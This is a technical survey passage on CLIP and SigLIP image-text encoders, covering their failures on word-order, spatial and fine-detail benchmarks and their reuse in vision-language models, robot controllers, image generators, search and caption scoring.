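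Trained models do worse than random numbers, which Anudeep and Poddar attribute to a difference between the two images that has nothing to do with word order. Suppose the first image has a cosine of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.29 with the other, and the second has 0.26 with its own and 0.25 with the other. Each image scores higher with its own caption. But the second caption scores 0.29 with the wrong image and 0.26 with the right one, because the first image is closer to both captions. It may show the plants and the lightbulb more clearly. The correct pairing still has the higher total, 0.56 against 0.54. About 60% of the image-score failures are of this type.

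Anudeep and Poddar average the two caption embeddings and remove that direction from both image embeddings, so that what the captions have in common no longer affects the comparison. They prove that this leaves the ranking of the two captions for each image unchanged and makes the group score equal to the original text score. For CLIP ViT-B/32, the group score rises from 9% to 31% without further training.

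A search engine can't use this correction, because the correction needs both candidate captions and a user types only one query. Removing the average of an unrelated pair of captions instead lowered the group score to 7%. The correction does give a fairer measure of the encoders. The group scores of around 10% exaggerate their weakness, but even the text scores are only 3 to 12 points above guessing.

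Items that require more than sensitivity to word order are far too few to account for most of the failures. Thrush and colleagues mark only 24 items as needing a non-literal reading, such as one in which the caption "it starts with Z and ends with A" describes a zebra, and 41 as requiring symbols to be interpreted.

### Confusable images, spatial relations and small details

All these tests vary the caption, whereas MMVP (Multimodal Visual Patterns) starts from the images. Its 300 images come from pairs that look clearly different to a person but have nearly the same CLIP embedding. Vision-language models answer questions about these images, which cover nine kinds of visual difference.

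Nearly identical embeddings can still preserve the difference between two images. Unit vectors with a cosine of 0.95 are 0.32 apart, which is most of the range that CLIP's image-text cosines normally cover. A classifier trained to use the right direction could easily separate such images.

*The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (Alam, Murali and colleagues, 2026) compared four image encoders on MMVP and several spatial tests by putting each into LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model that normally uses CLIP. One of them, AIMv2, learned by generating image patches and text in sequence, while the other three were trained by image-text matching.

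| Encoder in LLaVA-1.5 | MMVP | Spatial relations (VSR) | Counting (CountBenchQA) | Counting (TallyQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.7% | 55.8% | 46.8% | 70.7% |
| SigLIP | 43.3% | 54.9% | 58.1% | 67.2% |
| SigLIP 2 | 42.7% | 52.7% | 53.2% | 68.4% |
| AIMv2 | 51.3% | 56.2% | 73.9% | 71.0% |

Alam and colleagues blame CLIP-style training for the weak spatial results. AIMv2's lead on CountBenchQA supports this explanation, but the rest of the table fits it less well. On spatial relations, all four encoders are within four points of each other, and SigLIP 2 comes last even though it was trained to locate objects. Qwen2.5-VL, a separate vision-language model, scores 89.1% on the same test. The researchers also tried giving each attention layer the row and column of every patch. This raised all four encoders' VSR scores by 1.4 to 4.1 points but lowered all their CountBenchQA scores.

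A test without any text gives similarly poor results. *Same Space or Not*, a benchmark from October 2026, has 1,000 questions, each with four views of a scene, one of which contradicts the others. Each encoder's answer was the view whose embedding was least similar to the other three. CLIP models were right 19% to 22% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing, and 5% to 10% of the time when two objects had swapped places. Ordinary vision transformers did no better, so image-text training is not the specific cause. The selection rule may be part of the problem, since a large change of camera angle can alter an embedding more than swapping two objects does.

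Tomasini and colleagues built V\*-classification to test fine detail, using 191 photos that average 2,246 by 1,583 pixels. Each photo has one true caption and up to three false ones. The captions differ only in a small detail, such as whether the statues on a distant bridge are golden or white. Guessing gives 36.0%, and people score 98.6%.

| Model | Full photo | Crop around the detail |
|---|---|---|
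| SigLIP 2 So400m | 42.7% | 59.4% |
| MetaCLIP 2 H | 45.0% | 61.3% |
| Perception Encoder L | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| Clipstral | 40.3% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding 8B | 45.5% | 68.1% |

On the full photos, all 14 models scored within ten points of the 36% expected from guessing. With only 191 photos, a model that guesses could easily score seven points above or below that, so most of these scores aren't evidence of ability, and the ranking means little.

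The captions are long, and several text encoders cut them off, sometimes before the decisive words. This may explain why Perception Encoder L, which accepts only 32 text tokens, gains nothing from the crop, but it cannot explain why Clipstral and the Qwen model, which process the whole caption, still do badly on the full photos.

### Absent, lost in pooling, or unused

A model can fail these tests for three reasons. The encoder may never have extracted the information, which calls for a new encoder. The patch features may contain information that the pooled embedding lacks, which calls for access to the patch features. Or the information may be in the vectors, but the cosine score or the language model that receives them fails to use it, which calls only for a better way of reading the vectors.

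The simplest way to look for unused information is to freeze the encoder and train a linear classifier on its output. If the classifier succeeds, the information was there, but if it fails, the information may be absent or in a form that a linear classifier can't read. Radford and colleagues did this on the same 27 datasets. The first column below compares CLIP, using class names alone, with the trained ResNet-50 classifier. The second compares classifiers trained on CLIP's features with classifiers trained on features from an EfficientNet, the best ImageNet model of the time.

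| Task | CLIP with class names, against ResNet-50 | Classifier on CLIP's features, against EfficientNet |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | −37.1 points | +0.9 points |
| Distance to the nearest car | −34.0 | +2.3 |
| German traffic signs | −18.4 | +14.7 |
| Counting objects | −18.2 | −2.4 |

On the first three tasks, the problem is mainly that information in CLIP's features goes unused. The features separate types of land and kinds of traffic signs at least as well as the EfficientNet's, but the embeddings of the class names don't point in the right directions. Pooling had not removed the information, since the classifiers received only one vector per image. On most of the 27 datasets, using class names scored 10 to 25 points lower than a classifier trained on the same features.

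For counting, however, training a classifier on CLIP's features did not close the gap, and the EfficientNet's accuracy was also low. The number of objects is therefore either missing from the pooled vector or hard to extract from it. The LLaVA experiment's result on CountBenchQA is consistent with this, since changing only the encoder moved the score by 27 points, but the same change made almost no difference on TallyQA.

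The evidence is mixed on whether CLIP's embeddings record which attribute belongs to which object. Anudeep and Poddar cite work in which applying one linear map, trained once, to the frozen embeddings lets the cosine score recover these pairings. That would make this another case where the embeddings contain information that the standard cosine score doesn't use. But when they trained a similar scorer, it improved the Winoground group score by less than one point. The embeddings may retain colours and simple attributes but not roles and relations.

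SigLIP 2 segments images far better with a linear layer trained on its patch features than with the text embeddings of the class names, so those features contain more information about location than the image-text score shows. This may not hold for CLIP, because SigLIP 2's added losses act directly on the patch features.

The crops in V\*-classification are harder to interpret. They have the same pixel density as the full photo, so they give the encoder no additional detail about the statues. Clipstral's score still rises from 40.3% to 67.5% with the crops, which shows that it can recognise many of these details when little else is in view. This is consistent with a loss in pooling, where one small region competes with everything else in the scene. But the patch features may also be worse in the full photo, which has about 18,000 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, far more than most of these encoders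 processed per image in training. Training a classifier on the full photo's patches around the detail would help to distinguish between these explanations.

Language models provide the most direct evidence about unused information, because they receive the patch features and can learn to use them. On MMVP, which tests models on images that CLIP's embeddings barely distinguish, LLaVA-1.5 with a SigLIP encoder scores 43.3%. Gemma 3 4B, a Google model whose image encoder is also a version of SigLIP, scores 70.8%. A much better-trained language model can evidently get more out of this type of encoder. The comparison isn't clean, since Gemma 3 takes images of 896 by 896 pixels and the LLaVA versions took 256 by 256, and MMVP selects for CLIP's confusions rather than SigLIP's. On the spatial relations of VSR, however, Gemma 3 scores 55.1%, about the same as LLaVA with SigLIP.

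### What a single cosine can express

Kang and colleagues argued in 2025 that some of these failures are unavoidable for any model that reduces an image and a text to one vector each. As Anudeep and Poddar summarise it, they prove that embeddings cannot match attributes to objects if they are sums of vectors for the parts of a scene. The reason is easy to see. Let "a red cube and a blue sphere" have the embedding

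v(red) + v(cube) + v(blue) + v(sphere)

If a caption's embedding is the sum of one vector each for "red", "blue", "cube" and "sphere", then "a red cube and a blue sphere" and "a blue cube and a red sphere" have the same embedding and get the same score with every image.

The proof assumes that embeddings are sums of this kind, but cosine similarity does not require this. An encoder could have one vector for "red cube" and an unrelated one for "blue cube", and then the two sums would differ. A transformer can compute such combinations, because self-attention can add information about "red" to the vector for "cube" before pooling. Real encoders also differ too much in accuracy for the task to be strictly impossible. On ColorSwap, a test like Winoground in which the captions exchange colours, Anudeep and Poddar found that CLIP ViT-B/32 ranks both captions correctly for 35.7% of the items and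 SigLIP So400m for 67.3%, although both use a single cosine.

An additive code represents a combination as the sum of the vectors for its parts. With 1,000 objects and 100 attributes, it needs 1,100 vectors, while a separate vector for every combination would require 100,000. Applying the 48 relations in ARO to every ordered pair of 1,000 objects gives 48 million more combinations. An embedding of about a thousand numbers can hold that many directions only if many of them are close together, so their scores differ only slightly. Training that seldom tests these differences will tend to produce an additive code, because it is simpler and nearly as good for telling random captions apart.

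Kang and colleagues propose keeping a map of similarities for individual patches instead of one number for the whole image. This avoids the limit but gives up much of CLIP's convenience for search, because an index would have to store hundreds of vectors for each image instead of one and compare each query with all of them.

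## How other systems use the encoders

Many systems built on CLIP or SigLIP use only one of the two encoders and never compute a cosine similarity. Vision-language models, for example, need only the image encoder's patch features.

### One photo through LLaVA-1.5

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, which connects CLIP to a language model. Later that year, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) presented LLaVA-1.5, which consists of CLIP's image encoder, a projector, and Vicuna, a chat model based on Meta's Llama.

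Suppose a user uploads the photo of Pepper to LLaVA-1.5 and asks what colour her collar is. Preprocessing converts the photo to 336 by 336 pixels, the highest resolution available for OpenAI's CLIP. The image encoder, a ViT-L/14 with 24 layers, divides it into 24 by 24 patches and returns 576 patch features of 1,024 numbers each. LLaVA-1.5 uses these patch features instead of the image embedding.

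The projector then converts each patch feature z separately:

h = W₂ GELU(W₁ z + b₁) + b₂

W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, b₁ and b₂ are learned offsets, and GELU is a smooth function that keeps large positive numbers and suppresses negative ones. In the version with a 13-billion-parameter language model, h has 5,120 numbers, the same length as the vectors that represent words. *X-LLaVA* (2024), which adapts the design to two languages, describes the projector as turning a 576 by 1,024 table into a 576 by 5,120 one.

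The language model receives these 576 vectors along with the vectors for the question. Each position in the sequence is called a token, whether it comes from a patch or a piece of a word. The same layers process both kinds, and the model writes its answer one token at a time.

The image encoder doesn't receive the question, so it returns the same 576 vectors for a given image whatever the user asks. If those vectors don't encode the colour of the collar, the language model has to answer questions about it without that information.

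### What LLaVA trains

In the first training stage, only the projector learns. It trains on 558,000 image-caption pairs while the image encoder and the language model stay frozen. In the second stage, the projector and the language model train together on 665,000 examples of instructions and answers. The image encoder stays frozen throughout. Both stages use the language model's usual loss, applied to the tokens x₁, x₂, … of the correct answer:

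L = −Σᵢ ln p(xᵢ | image, instruction, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

GPT-4, used as a text-only model, generated about 158,000 of the instruction examples. It wrote questions and answers about photos using only their captions and the coordinates of boxes around objects.

The two stages take about 6 and 20 hours on eight A100 GPUs, or roughly 210 GPU-hours in total. Less training may be enough, since the model kept more than 98% of its performance when Liu and colleagues removed a random half of the training data.

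The projector seems to matter less than the language model. Replacing the original LLaVA's single linear layer with two layers raised the score on MM-Vet, a test of open-ended questions about images, from 26.3 to 27.8. Using a 13-billion-parameter language model instead of a 7-billion-parameter one raised the score from 31.1 to 36.1.

CLIP's limit of 336 pixels is a more serious constraint. A variant called LLaVA-1.5-HD avoids this limit by cutting a larger image into up to six squares of 224 pixels and encoding each one separately. It then joins their features and adds those of a reduced copy of the whole image, for a total of up to 1,792 patch features. No single square shows the whole scene, so leaving out the reduced copy lowered the MM-Vet score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 35.1 to 31.9.

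Low resolution may also lead a model to make things up. Some training answers describe details too small for the encoder to capture, so the language model learns to state details for which it has no evidence. Liu and colleagues offer this explanation for their finding that such errors fell considerably at 448 pixels. If they are right, removing errors from the training answers would not be enough, because even correct answers can describe details the encoder misses.

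### PaliGemma, Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL

Later vision-language models kept the three parts but made different choices about the number of tokens and the training of the encoder.

| Model | Image encoder | Patch features and tokens per image | Projector | Encoder weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 576 features, 576 tokens | Two layers | Frozen |
| PaliGemma | SigLIP So400m/14, 224, 448 or 896 pixels | 256, 1,024 or 4,096 of each | One linear layer | Trained with the rest |
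| Gemma 3 | SigLIP, about 400 million parameters, 896 pixels | 4,096 features, 256 tokens | Averaging, then one linear layer | Fine-tuned first, then frozen |
| Qwen3-VL | SigLIP 2 So400m, or Large in the two smallest models | Varies with the image, one token per four features | Two layers | Trained further, alone and with the rest |

Beyer, Steiner and colleagues (2024) combined a public SigLIP checkpoint with Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, in *PaliGemma*. They tried more complicated projectors but found no clear advantage over a single linear layer. This differs from LLaVA's result, perhaps because PaliGemma trains all its weights on a billion examples, which gives the encoder and language model plenty of opportunity to adapt to each other.

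Freezing the encoder was common at this stage, partly because earlier research had found that joint training made image encoders worse. Beyer and colleagues trained it anyway, because they expected tasks such as captioning and locating objects to teach it the spatial relations that CLIP and SigLIP often miss. Joint training is most likely to harm the encoder at the start, when the language model can't yet interpret the image tokens and its errors would lead to unhelpful changes in the encoder. Beyer and colleagues therefore raised the encoder's learning rate slowly from zero.

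PaliGemma also lets image tokens attend to the question inside the language model. SigLIP produces the same patch features for an image whatever the question, but the language model can process them differently depending on what the user asks.

At 896 pixels, PaliGemma passes 4,096 tokens to its language model. Gemma 3 starts with the same number of patch features but passes on only 256 tokens. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Gemma 3 averages each 4-by-4 block of features, so that each token covers 56 by 56 pixels, and then applies a linear projection. This saves a lot of computation in the language model, but the averaging can lose small details.

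According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google fine-tuned the encoder on visual assistant tasks, froze it, and used it in all three Gemma 3 models that accept images. Freezing the encoder let the developers compute the vectors for each training image in advance, so they didn't have to run it while training the language models. The encoder resizes every image to a square, which can make text unreadable and small objects disappear. An optional step divides such images into crops, much as LLaVA-1.5-HD does, and encodes each crop at full resolution.

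Alibaba's Qwen3-VL changes its encoder the most. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the developers started from the official SigLIP 2 weights and trained them on images of varying size. After attaching the language model, they trained only the projector on 67 billion tokens, then all the weights on about 2.1 trillion. The projector merges each 2-by-2 block of patch features into one token. If the patches are 16 pixels wide, a 1,024-by-1,024-pixel image gives 4,096 features and 1,024 tokens.

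Qwen3-VL also takes features from three levels inside the encoder, passes each set through its own projector, and adds the results to the image tokens in the first three layers of the language model. This does not lengthen the sequence. The method adapts the earlier DeepStack method, which added features from higher-resolution crops. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that, unlike the original, Qwen3-VL's version supplies no more resolution, because it draws on the same patches at different depths.

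It is uncertain how much DeepStack helps. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), on another vision-language model, found that it made training converge faster but did not meaningfully improve benchmark results.

### Robot controllers

A vision-language-action model is a vision-language model whose output controls a robot. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey comparing 22 of them, describes the usual method as fine-tuning a pretrained vision-language model to produce actions. The robot therefore uses whichever image encoder the pretrained model has.

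*OpenVLA* (2024) passes the camera image through two encoders, SigLIP and DINOv2, the second of which was trained on images without text. For each image patch, the system joins the two encoders' feature vectors end to end, which makes the vector longer but doesn't add tokens. A two-layer projector then passes these vectors to Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, which also receives an instruction.

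The language model then produces seven numbers that specify the next movement. The researchers divide the usual range of each number into 256 intervals and assign each interval to one of the 256 least used tokens in Llama's vocabulary, so the model can predict a movement in the same way it predicts the next word.

OpenVLA started as Prismatic, a vision-language model trained on LLaVA-1.5's data, and was then trained to control robots. The researchers chose Prismatic after comparing it with LLaVA and an older model, IDEFICS-1. On tasks in which the robot had to pick the right object from several, LLaVA's success rate was 35 percentage points higher than IDEFICS-1's, and Prismatic's was roughly another 10 points higher. The researchers attribute Prismatic's gain over LLaVA to its combination of SigLIP and DINOv2, but the two models differ in other ways too, so the comparison does not isolate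 the effect of the encoders.

Freezing the image encoders usually gives better vision-language models, but for OpenVLA, fine-tuning them was crucial. The researchers suspect that the original features lack the precise spatial detail needed to grasp things, which fits the weakness of SigLIP's patch features on localisation tests. Raising the image resolution from 224 to 384 pixels tripled the training time but made no difference to success rates.

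Other controllers get SigLIP by building on PaliGemma. *π0* (2024) presents one that combines PaliGemma with a component that generates continuous movements. According to the paper, any vision-language model could serve as the base. Smaller controllers also use the encoders. *PokeVLA* (2026) combines SigLIP and DINOv2 with a language model of half a billion parameters.

Attaching a new component to a pretrained model can damage what the model has already learned. Kadam and Parsa report that an untrained action component can have this effect on a vision-language model. One remedy is to block the new component's gradients from reaching the older weights and train those weights on actions expressed as tokens instead. PaliGemma addresses the same problem by raising its image encoder's learning rate slowly at the start of training.

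### A prompt in Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder. It is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes a little at each step until an image remains. *CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion* (2025) explains that the model does this on a compressed version of the image, and that a separate network turns the result into pixels.

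For the prompt "a red cube on top of a blue sphere", CLIP's text encoder returns one vector per token. Each vector depends only on its own token and the ones before it, so the vector for "cube" can include the information that the cube is red, but the vector for "red" contains nothing about the cube.

The generator uses these vectors through cross-attention. At each place i in the unfinished image, it computes a query qᵢ. It also computes a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ from each text vector, and then adds

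Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, with aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

to the representation of that place, where d is the length of a key. A region that is becoming the sphere can give high weight to "blue" and "sphere" and low weight to the other words. This happens in several layers and at every denoising step.

The text encoder stays frozen while the generator learns to use its vectors. This process does not use CLIP's image encoder or cosine similarity.

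### DALL-E 2 and the image embedding

OpenAI's DALL-E 2, from 2022, generates images from CLIP's image embeddings. *Image Generation Models* (2026) describes how its developers froze a CLIP model and trained two further models. For a caption y, an image x and its image embedding z, the method rests on

p(x | y) = p(x, z | y) = p(z | y) p(x | z, y)

The first step holds because CLIP always gives the same embedding for the same image, so including z adds no uncertainty. One new model generates a plausible image embedding for the caption, and the other generates an image from that embedding. Further diffusion models then increase the image's resolution. The developers called the method unCLIP because it runs CLIP's image encoder in reverse.

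The generator can't simply use the caption's embedding in place of z, because of the modality gap between image and text embeddings. A caption also leaves most of a picture unspecified, including the viewpoint and background, so it fits many different image embeddings.

In this design, the image depends heavily on a single vector. If that vector does not record which of two objects is red, the second model has to get this from the caption, or it may make the wrong one red. Stable Diffusion avoids this problem by keeping a vector for each token in the caption.

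### From CLIP to language models in image generators

Newer generators have gradually reduced CLIP's role. Google's Imagen (2022) used T5, a transformer trained only on text, and produced better images for difficult prompts. Other developers then combined T5 with CLIP. *oboro* (2025), which presents a Japanese image generator, says they did this because T5 is better at handling spatial relations and text that should appear in the picture.

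| Generator | Text encoder | What the generator takes |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) and XL (2023) | CLIP | Mainly the sequence of vectors |
| Stable Diffusion 3 (2024) | Two CLIP models and T5 | All three sequences and both CLIP text embeddings |
| FLUX.1 (2024) | CLIP and T5 | T5's sequence and CLIP's text embedding |
| FLUX.2 (2025) | A language model from the Mistral or Qwen families | The language model's vectors |
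| Qwen-Image (2025) | A Qwen language model | The language model's vectors |

The details for Stable Diffusion 3 and the FLUX models come from *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues, 2026). *Large Language Models are Universal Reasoners for Visual Generation* (2026) describes Qwen-Image as part of the same trend.

The newest generators rely less on CLIP to encode text. FLUX.1 takes only one vector from CLIP, and FLUX.2 no longer uses it. *Generative Models* (2026) is therefore out of date for these models, since it called CLIP the dominant text encoder for state-of-the-art generators as recently as August 2026, naming Stable Diffusion, DALL-E and Flux. The change is not complete, though. *GRAN-TED* (2025) describes recent generators as either replacing the older encoders with language models or adding language models to them.

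A better text encoder may matter less than this trend suggests. Spingarn and colleagues replaced the vector for each word in a prompt with an average of that word's vectors from unrelated sentences where it appeared at the same position. The average keeps the word's meaning and position but removes everything specific to the prompt, such as which noun an adjective describes. Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 and FLUX.2 still produced images about as good as with the original vectors, even for prompts that involved counting, spatial relations or several coloured objects. The generator can apparently work out from word order which colour belongs to which object.

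So CLIP's poor results on word-order tests do not necessarily apply to a generator that receives the full sequence of vectors. The experiment does not show whether they apply to Stable Diffusion 1.5 or XL, because all three generators it tested also use T5 or a language model.

The results are somewhat less certain because the main judge of the images was Gemma 3, which uses a SigLIP encoder and may miss the errors in position and number that the experiment was meant to detect. Spingarn and colleagues found the same trends with other measures, but one of these was the CLIP score, which has similar weaknesses. They also report results from a Qwen3 model.

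### Search by nearest neighbour

A search engine uses both encoders without further training. It compares the query's embedding with an index of image embeddings and returns the images with the highest cosine similarity.

An index of a million images takes about 2 GB if each embedding has 1,024 numbers stored at two bytes each. A query requires a million dot products, or about a billion multiplications, which modern hardware can do in a fraction of a second. For much larger collections, approximate methods compare the query with only the part of the index likely to contain the best matches, so they occasionally miss one.

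The same index has other uses. Searching it with a photo finds similar pictures. If the index stores embeddings of class names instead, the nearest one gives the image's label. Images with nearly identical embeddings are probably copies, so a developer can use the index to remove duplicates from a dataset. Mistral describes search, classification and deduplication as the same lookup in its announcement of Clipstral, which it released with open weights on November 30, 2026.

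Clipstral follows CLIP's design closely, with two separate encoders and the softmax loss. It has 1.24 billion parameters, 783 million of them in the text encoder, which accepts text of any length. The image encoder processes images at their original size and shape. It pools the patch vectors by taking the largest value at each position, then maps the result to a 1,024-number embedding. For videos, a small additional transformer processes the patches from all the frames together.

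Clipstral's first result is correct 80.2% of the time on average across six image retrieval benchmarks, the best score among open models with up to 4 billion parameters. Its lead is much smaller in classification, where it scores 79.2% and the largest SigLIP 2 scores 78.4%. Meta's largest Perception Encoder scores higher than both, at 81.6%.

Separate encoders have a disadvantage when a query combines a picture with words, such as a photo of a jacket and the text "the same in green". CLIP can embed the photo and the text separately and add the two vectors, but the text can't affect which parts of the photo the image encoder emphasizes. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that processes such a query as one sequence. The model, adapted from Google's Gemma 4 language model, can embed text, images, video, sound and any mixture of them. Users can shorten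 its embeddings from 768 numbers to 128, which makes a search index six times smaller.

According to *Clipstral*, models adapted in this way are competitive at retrieval but trail the best separate encoders at classifying images. Developers therefore still have a reason to train new CLIP-style models for search.

### CLIPScore and safety checkers

Hessel and colleagues defined CLIPScore, their grade for image captions, as

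CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(x, y), 0)

where x and y are the embeddings of the image and the caption. The factor of 2.5 stretches the usual range of cosines to roughly 0 to 1. A cosine of 0.30 gives a score of 0.75. The method needs no captions written by people for comparison, so it can grade any caption for any image. Developers of image generators use it in the other direction, to measure how well a generated picture fits its prompt.

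CLIPScore depends on the quality of CLIP's embeddings. A generator that draws a blue cube on a red sphere when the prompt asked for the opposite may lose few points, because CLIP gives the two descriptions similar scores. CLIPScore is therefore better at checking whether the requested objects are present than at checking how they are arranged. It is also unreliable for comparing different prompts, because CLIP's training favours specific captions over common ones.

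Safety checkers use the image embedding to detect unwanted content. One kind compares it with stored embeddings of forbidden concepts and blocks the image if any cosine similarity exceeds a threshold. The checker distributed with Stable Diffusion works this way. Rare and common concepts produce different similarities even when both are clearly visible, so each concept needs its own threshold. The other kind is a small classifier trained on the embeddings of images that people have labelled as acceptable or not.

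Either kind of check adds almost no computation if a service has already embedded its images for search. But the result depends on what the embedding contains, as it did with LAION's failed filter for illegal images.

### Why developers reuse the encoders

The first reason is that the weights are public. The developers of PaliGemma and Qwen3-VL started from the released files.

Reuse also avoids most of the training computation. The image-text stage of Clipstral's training took 6.1 days on 512 H100 GPUs, or about 75,000 GPU-hours, and used 7.6 billion image-text pairs. That excludes the earlier training of the two networks Mistral started from. LLaVA-1.5 needed about 210 GPU-hours on slower A100s. The tasks differ, but the gap shows why a university group could build a vision-language model and would have struggled to train its own CLIP.

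A third advantage is that the features already relate to language, so a small projector trained on half a million captions can make CLIP's features usable by a language model. STEP3-VL-10B reports that a DINOv3 encoder, which was trained on images alone, learned more slowly in its system. OpenVLA and PokeVLA add an image-only encoder for its spatial detail but keep SigLIP for recognising what things are.

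Developers can replace either the image encoder or the language model and keep the other, because the encoder returns a sequence of vectors and the language model accepts a sequence of vectors. *PaliGemma 2* (2024) keeps the SigLIP encoder and replaces the language model with newer ones of three sizes. The larger versions brought substantial gains.

Replacing the encoder takes more work. Even SigLIP 2, which Tschannen and colleagues designed as a replacement for SigLIP, produces vectors of the same shape but with different values for the same input. After the switch, a search engine has to embed its whole collection again, and a vision-language model needs at least a newly trained projector.

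### How widespread the dependence is

The evidence on how many systems depend on these encoders is mostly qualitative. For example, *OpenVLA* described CLIP and SigLIP in 2024 as the "more commonly used" image encoders in vision-language models. Some developers have since moved away from them. Besides the change in image generators, Google's Gemma 4 12B works without an image encoder.

Many systems use CLIP or SigLIP indirectly. The controller π0 contains a version of SigLIP that came through PaliGemma. T5Gemma 2, another Google model family, uses the same SigLIP encoder as Gemma 3. Some rivals also depend on these encoders. C-RADIOv4, an NVIDIA image encoder trained to imitate several other models, needs SigLIP 2's text encoder to compare images with text. Qwen3-VL-Embedding, which competes with CLIP-type models in search, is adapted from Qwen3-VL and so descends from SigLIP 2.

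All these systems contain their own copies of the weights, and several have changed them through further training. If a corrected version of SigLIP were released, each developer would therefore have to install it and retrain the parts that depend on it.

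## Whether multimodal models need a separately pretrained encoder

Most vision-language models start from an image encoder that another team trained, usually to match images with captions. A developer can also train a new encoder together with the language model or use no encoder, and large models of both these kinds appeared in 2026. The disadvantage of not reusing CLIP or SigLIP seems to depend mostly on how much image data the rest of the system trains on.

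### Seventy encoders with the same recipe

*A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (October 2026) provides the broadest evidence for reuse. It paired 70 encoders with each of three small language models, then trained the 210 resulting vision-language models with LLaVA-1.5's two stages and data, keeping the encoders frozen. SigLIP 2 had the best average score with Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. MetaCLIP 2 came first with SmolLM2-1.7B, but by less than 0.1 points.

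These are some of the scores with Qwen2.5-1.5B:

| Encoder | Average of 11 tests | Text in photos (TextVQA) | Documents (DocVQA) | Is the object there? (POPE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 So400m/16, 512 pixels | 55.0 | 47.8 | 26.2 | 84.9 |
| SigLIP 2 So400m/14, 224 pixels | 53.0 | 37.6 | 15.7 | 89.4 |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14, 224 pixels | 49.8 | 32.6 | 14.2 | 89.2 |
| DINOv2 ViT-G/14 | 44.4 | 10.7 | 7.8 | 88.8 |

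Part of SigLIP 2's lead over CLIP comes from resolution. Its average lead is 5.2 points at 512 pixels but 3.3 points at 224 pixels, the resolution CLIP uses.

DINOv2, which was trained on images without captions, is almost as good as CLIP at telling whether an object is present. It is far worse at reading text in images, although the version tested has over three times as many parameters as CLIP's image encoder. The lack of captions is a more likely cause than the choice of training images. Web-SSL DINO, also trained without captions, used the same kind of web images as MetaCLIP but scores 11.9 on TextVQA, compared with 29.4 for a MetaCLIP ViT-L/14.

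The traditional measure of an encoder's quality, the accuracy of a linear classifier on its features, predicts the ranking only moderately, with rank correlations of 0.48 to 0.59. The researchers propose a better predictor called RAVEL, which needs no training and has rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.90. For each picture in a set of captioned images, RAVEL finds the 100 pictures with the most similar patch features and the 100 whose captions the language model represents most similarly to the picture's own. The score is the average overlap between the two lists. A frozen encoder therefore seems to work best when it groups images much as the language model groups their descriptions, and training on captions encourages this.

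Small differences in this ranking mean little. SigLIP 2's Large model at 512 pixels averages 54.5 with Qwen2.5 but 39.2 with Qwen3, while the same model at 384 pixels averages 52.6 with Qwen3. The 39.2 looks more like the result of a failed training run than a property of the encoder. All the language models have fewer than 2 billion parameters, and none of the 210 combinations scores above 15.1% on questions about charts.

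RICE-ViT, an encoder trained to classify regions of images, including regions with text, outperforms SigLIP 2 on some tasks. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) compares encoders within LLaVA-NeXT, a later version of LLaVA. At 378 pixels, RICE-ViT beat SigLIP 2 on 9 of 14 benchmarks, leading by 4.9 points on charts, 4.4 on infographics and 3.5 on documents.

Comparisons like these rank pretrained encoders against each other, so they can't show whether a model needs one at all. They also don't count the resources used to train the encoder.

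### Counting every stage of training

For *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained everything themselves, including the language models, to try to determine whether multimodal models need a separately pretrained encoder. The team, from Meta and New York University, includes one of SigLIP's developers and the lead developer of MetaCLIP.

They give each model the same "lifetime compute", the sum of the computation in every stage that leads to it:

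C_lifetime = Σₛ Cₛ

The training budget covers encoder pretraining, any training on text alone, and joint training on images and text. It excludes the final instruction tuning, which is the same for every model. Pretraining an encoder therefore leaves less of the budget for joint training.

The compute used to train a released encoder is easy to overlook. SigLIP 2's 40 billion training examples amount to about 10 trillion image tokens. Training its 400-million-parameter image encoder alone took about 2.4 × 10²² operations, by the usual estimate of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. That is more than twice the total compute in one of the study's main comparisons, which used 1.04 × 10²² operations for a language model with 1.7 billion parameters.

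A conventional encoder is pretrained on images, has parameters used only for images, and sits in front of the language model. A developer could choose each of these features separately, and Brown and colleagues compare four designs that differ in them.

| Design | Separate pretraining | Parameters only for images | Separate network before the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained encoder | Yes | Yes | Yes |
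| From-scratch encoder | No | Yes | Yes |
| Encoder-free model | No | No | No |
| Vision-only modules inside the language model | No | Yes | No |

The encoders have 400 million parameters in 27 layers. In the encoder-free model, a single linear layer turns each image patch into a token. All the language models use the Qwen3 architecture but start from random weights. During joint training, 70% of the sequences are text and 30% are images with captions, and each 224-pixel image becomes 256 tokens. The main score is the average over 16 visual question-answering benchmarks after instruction tuning at 448 pixels.

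### Pretraining gave no clear advantage

The team pretrained encoders in four ways. One was to match images with texts, as CLIP does, using MetaCLIP's method. Another used images alone. The other two used captioning. Cap predicts the caption word by word, while CapPa sometimes predicts all the words at once, as SigLIP 2's decoder does.

With the 1.7-billion-parameter language model, all four were about as good as the from-scratch encoder when pretraining took 7.4% or 15% of the budget. When pretraining took 60%, results on both images and text were clearly worse. The from-scratch encoder also matched or beat the MetaCLIP encoder at every budget and language model size compared.

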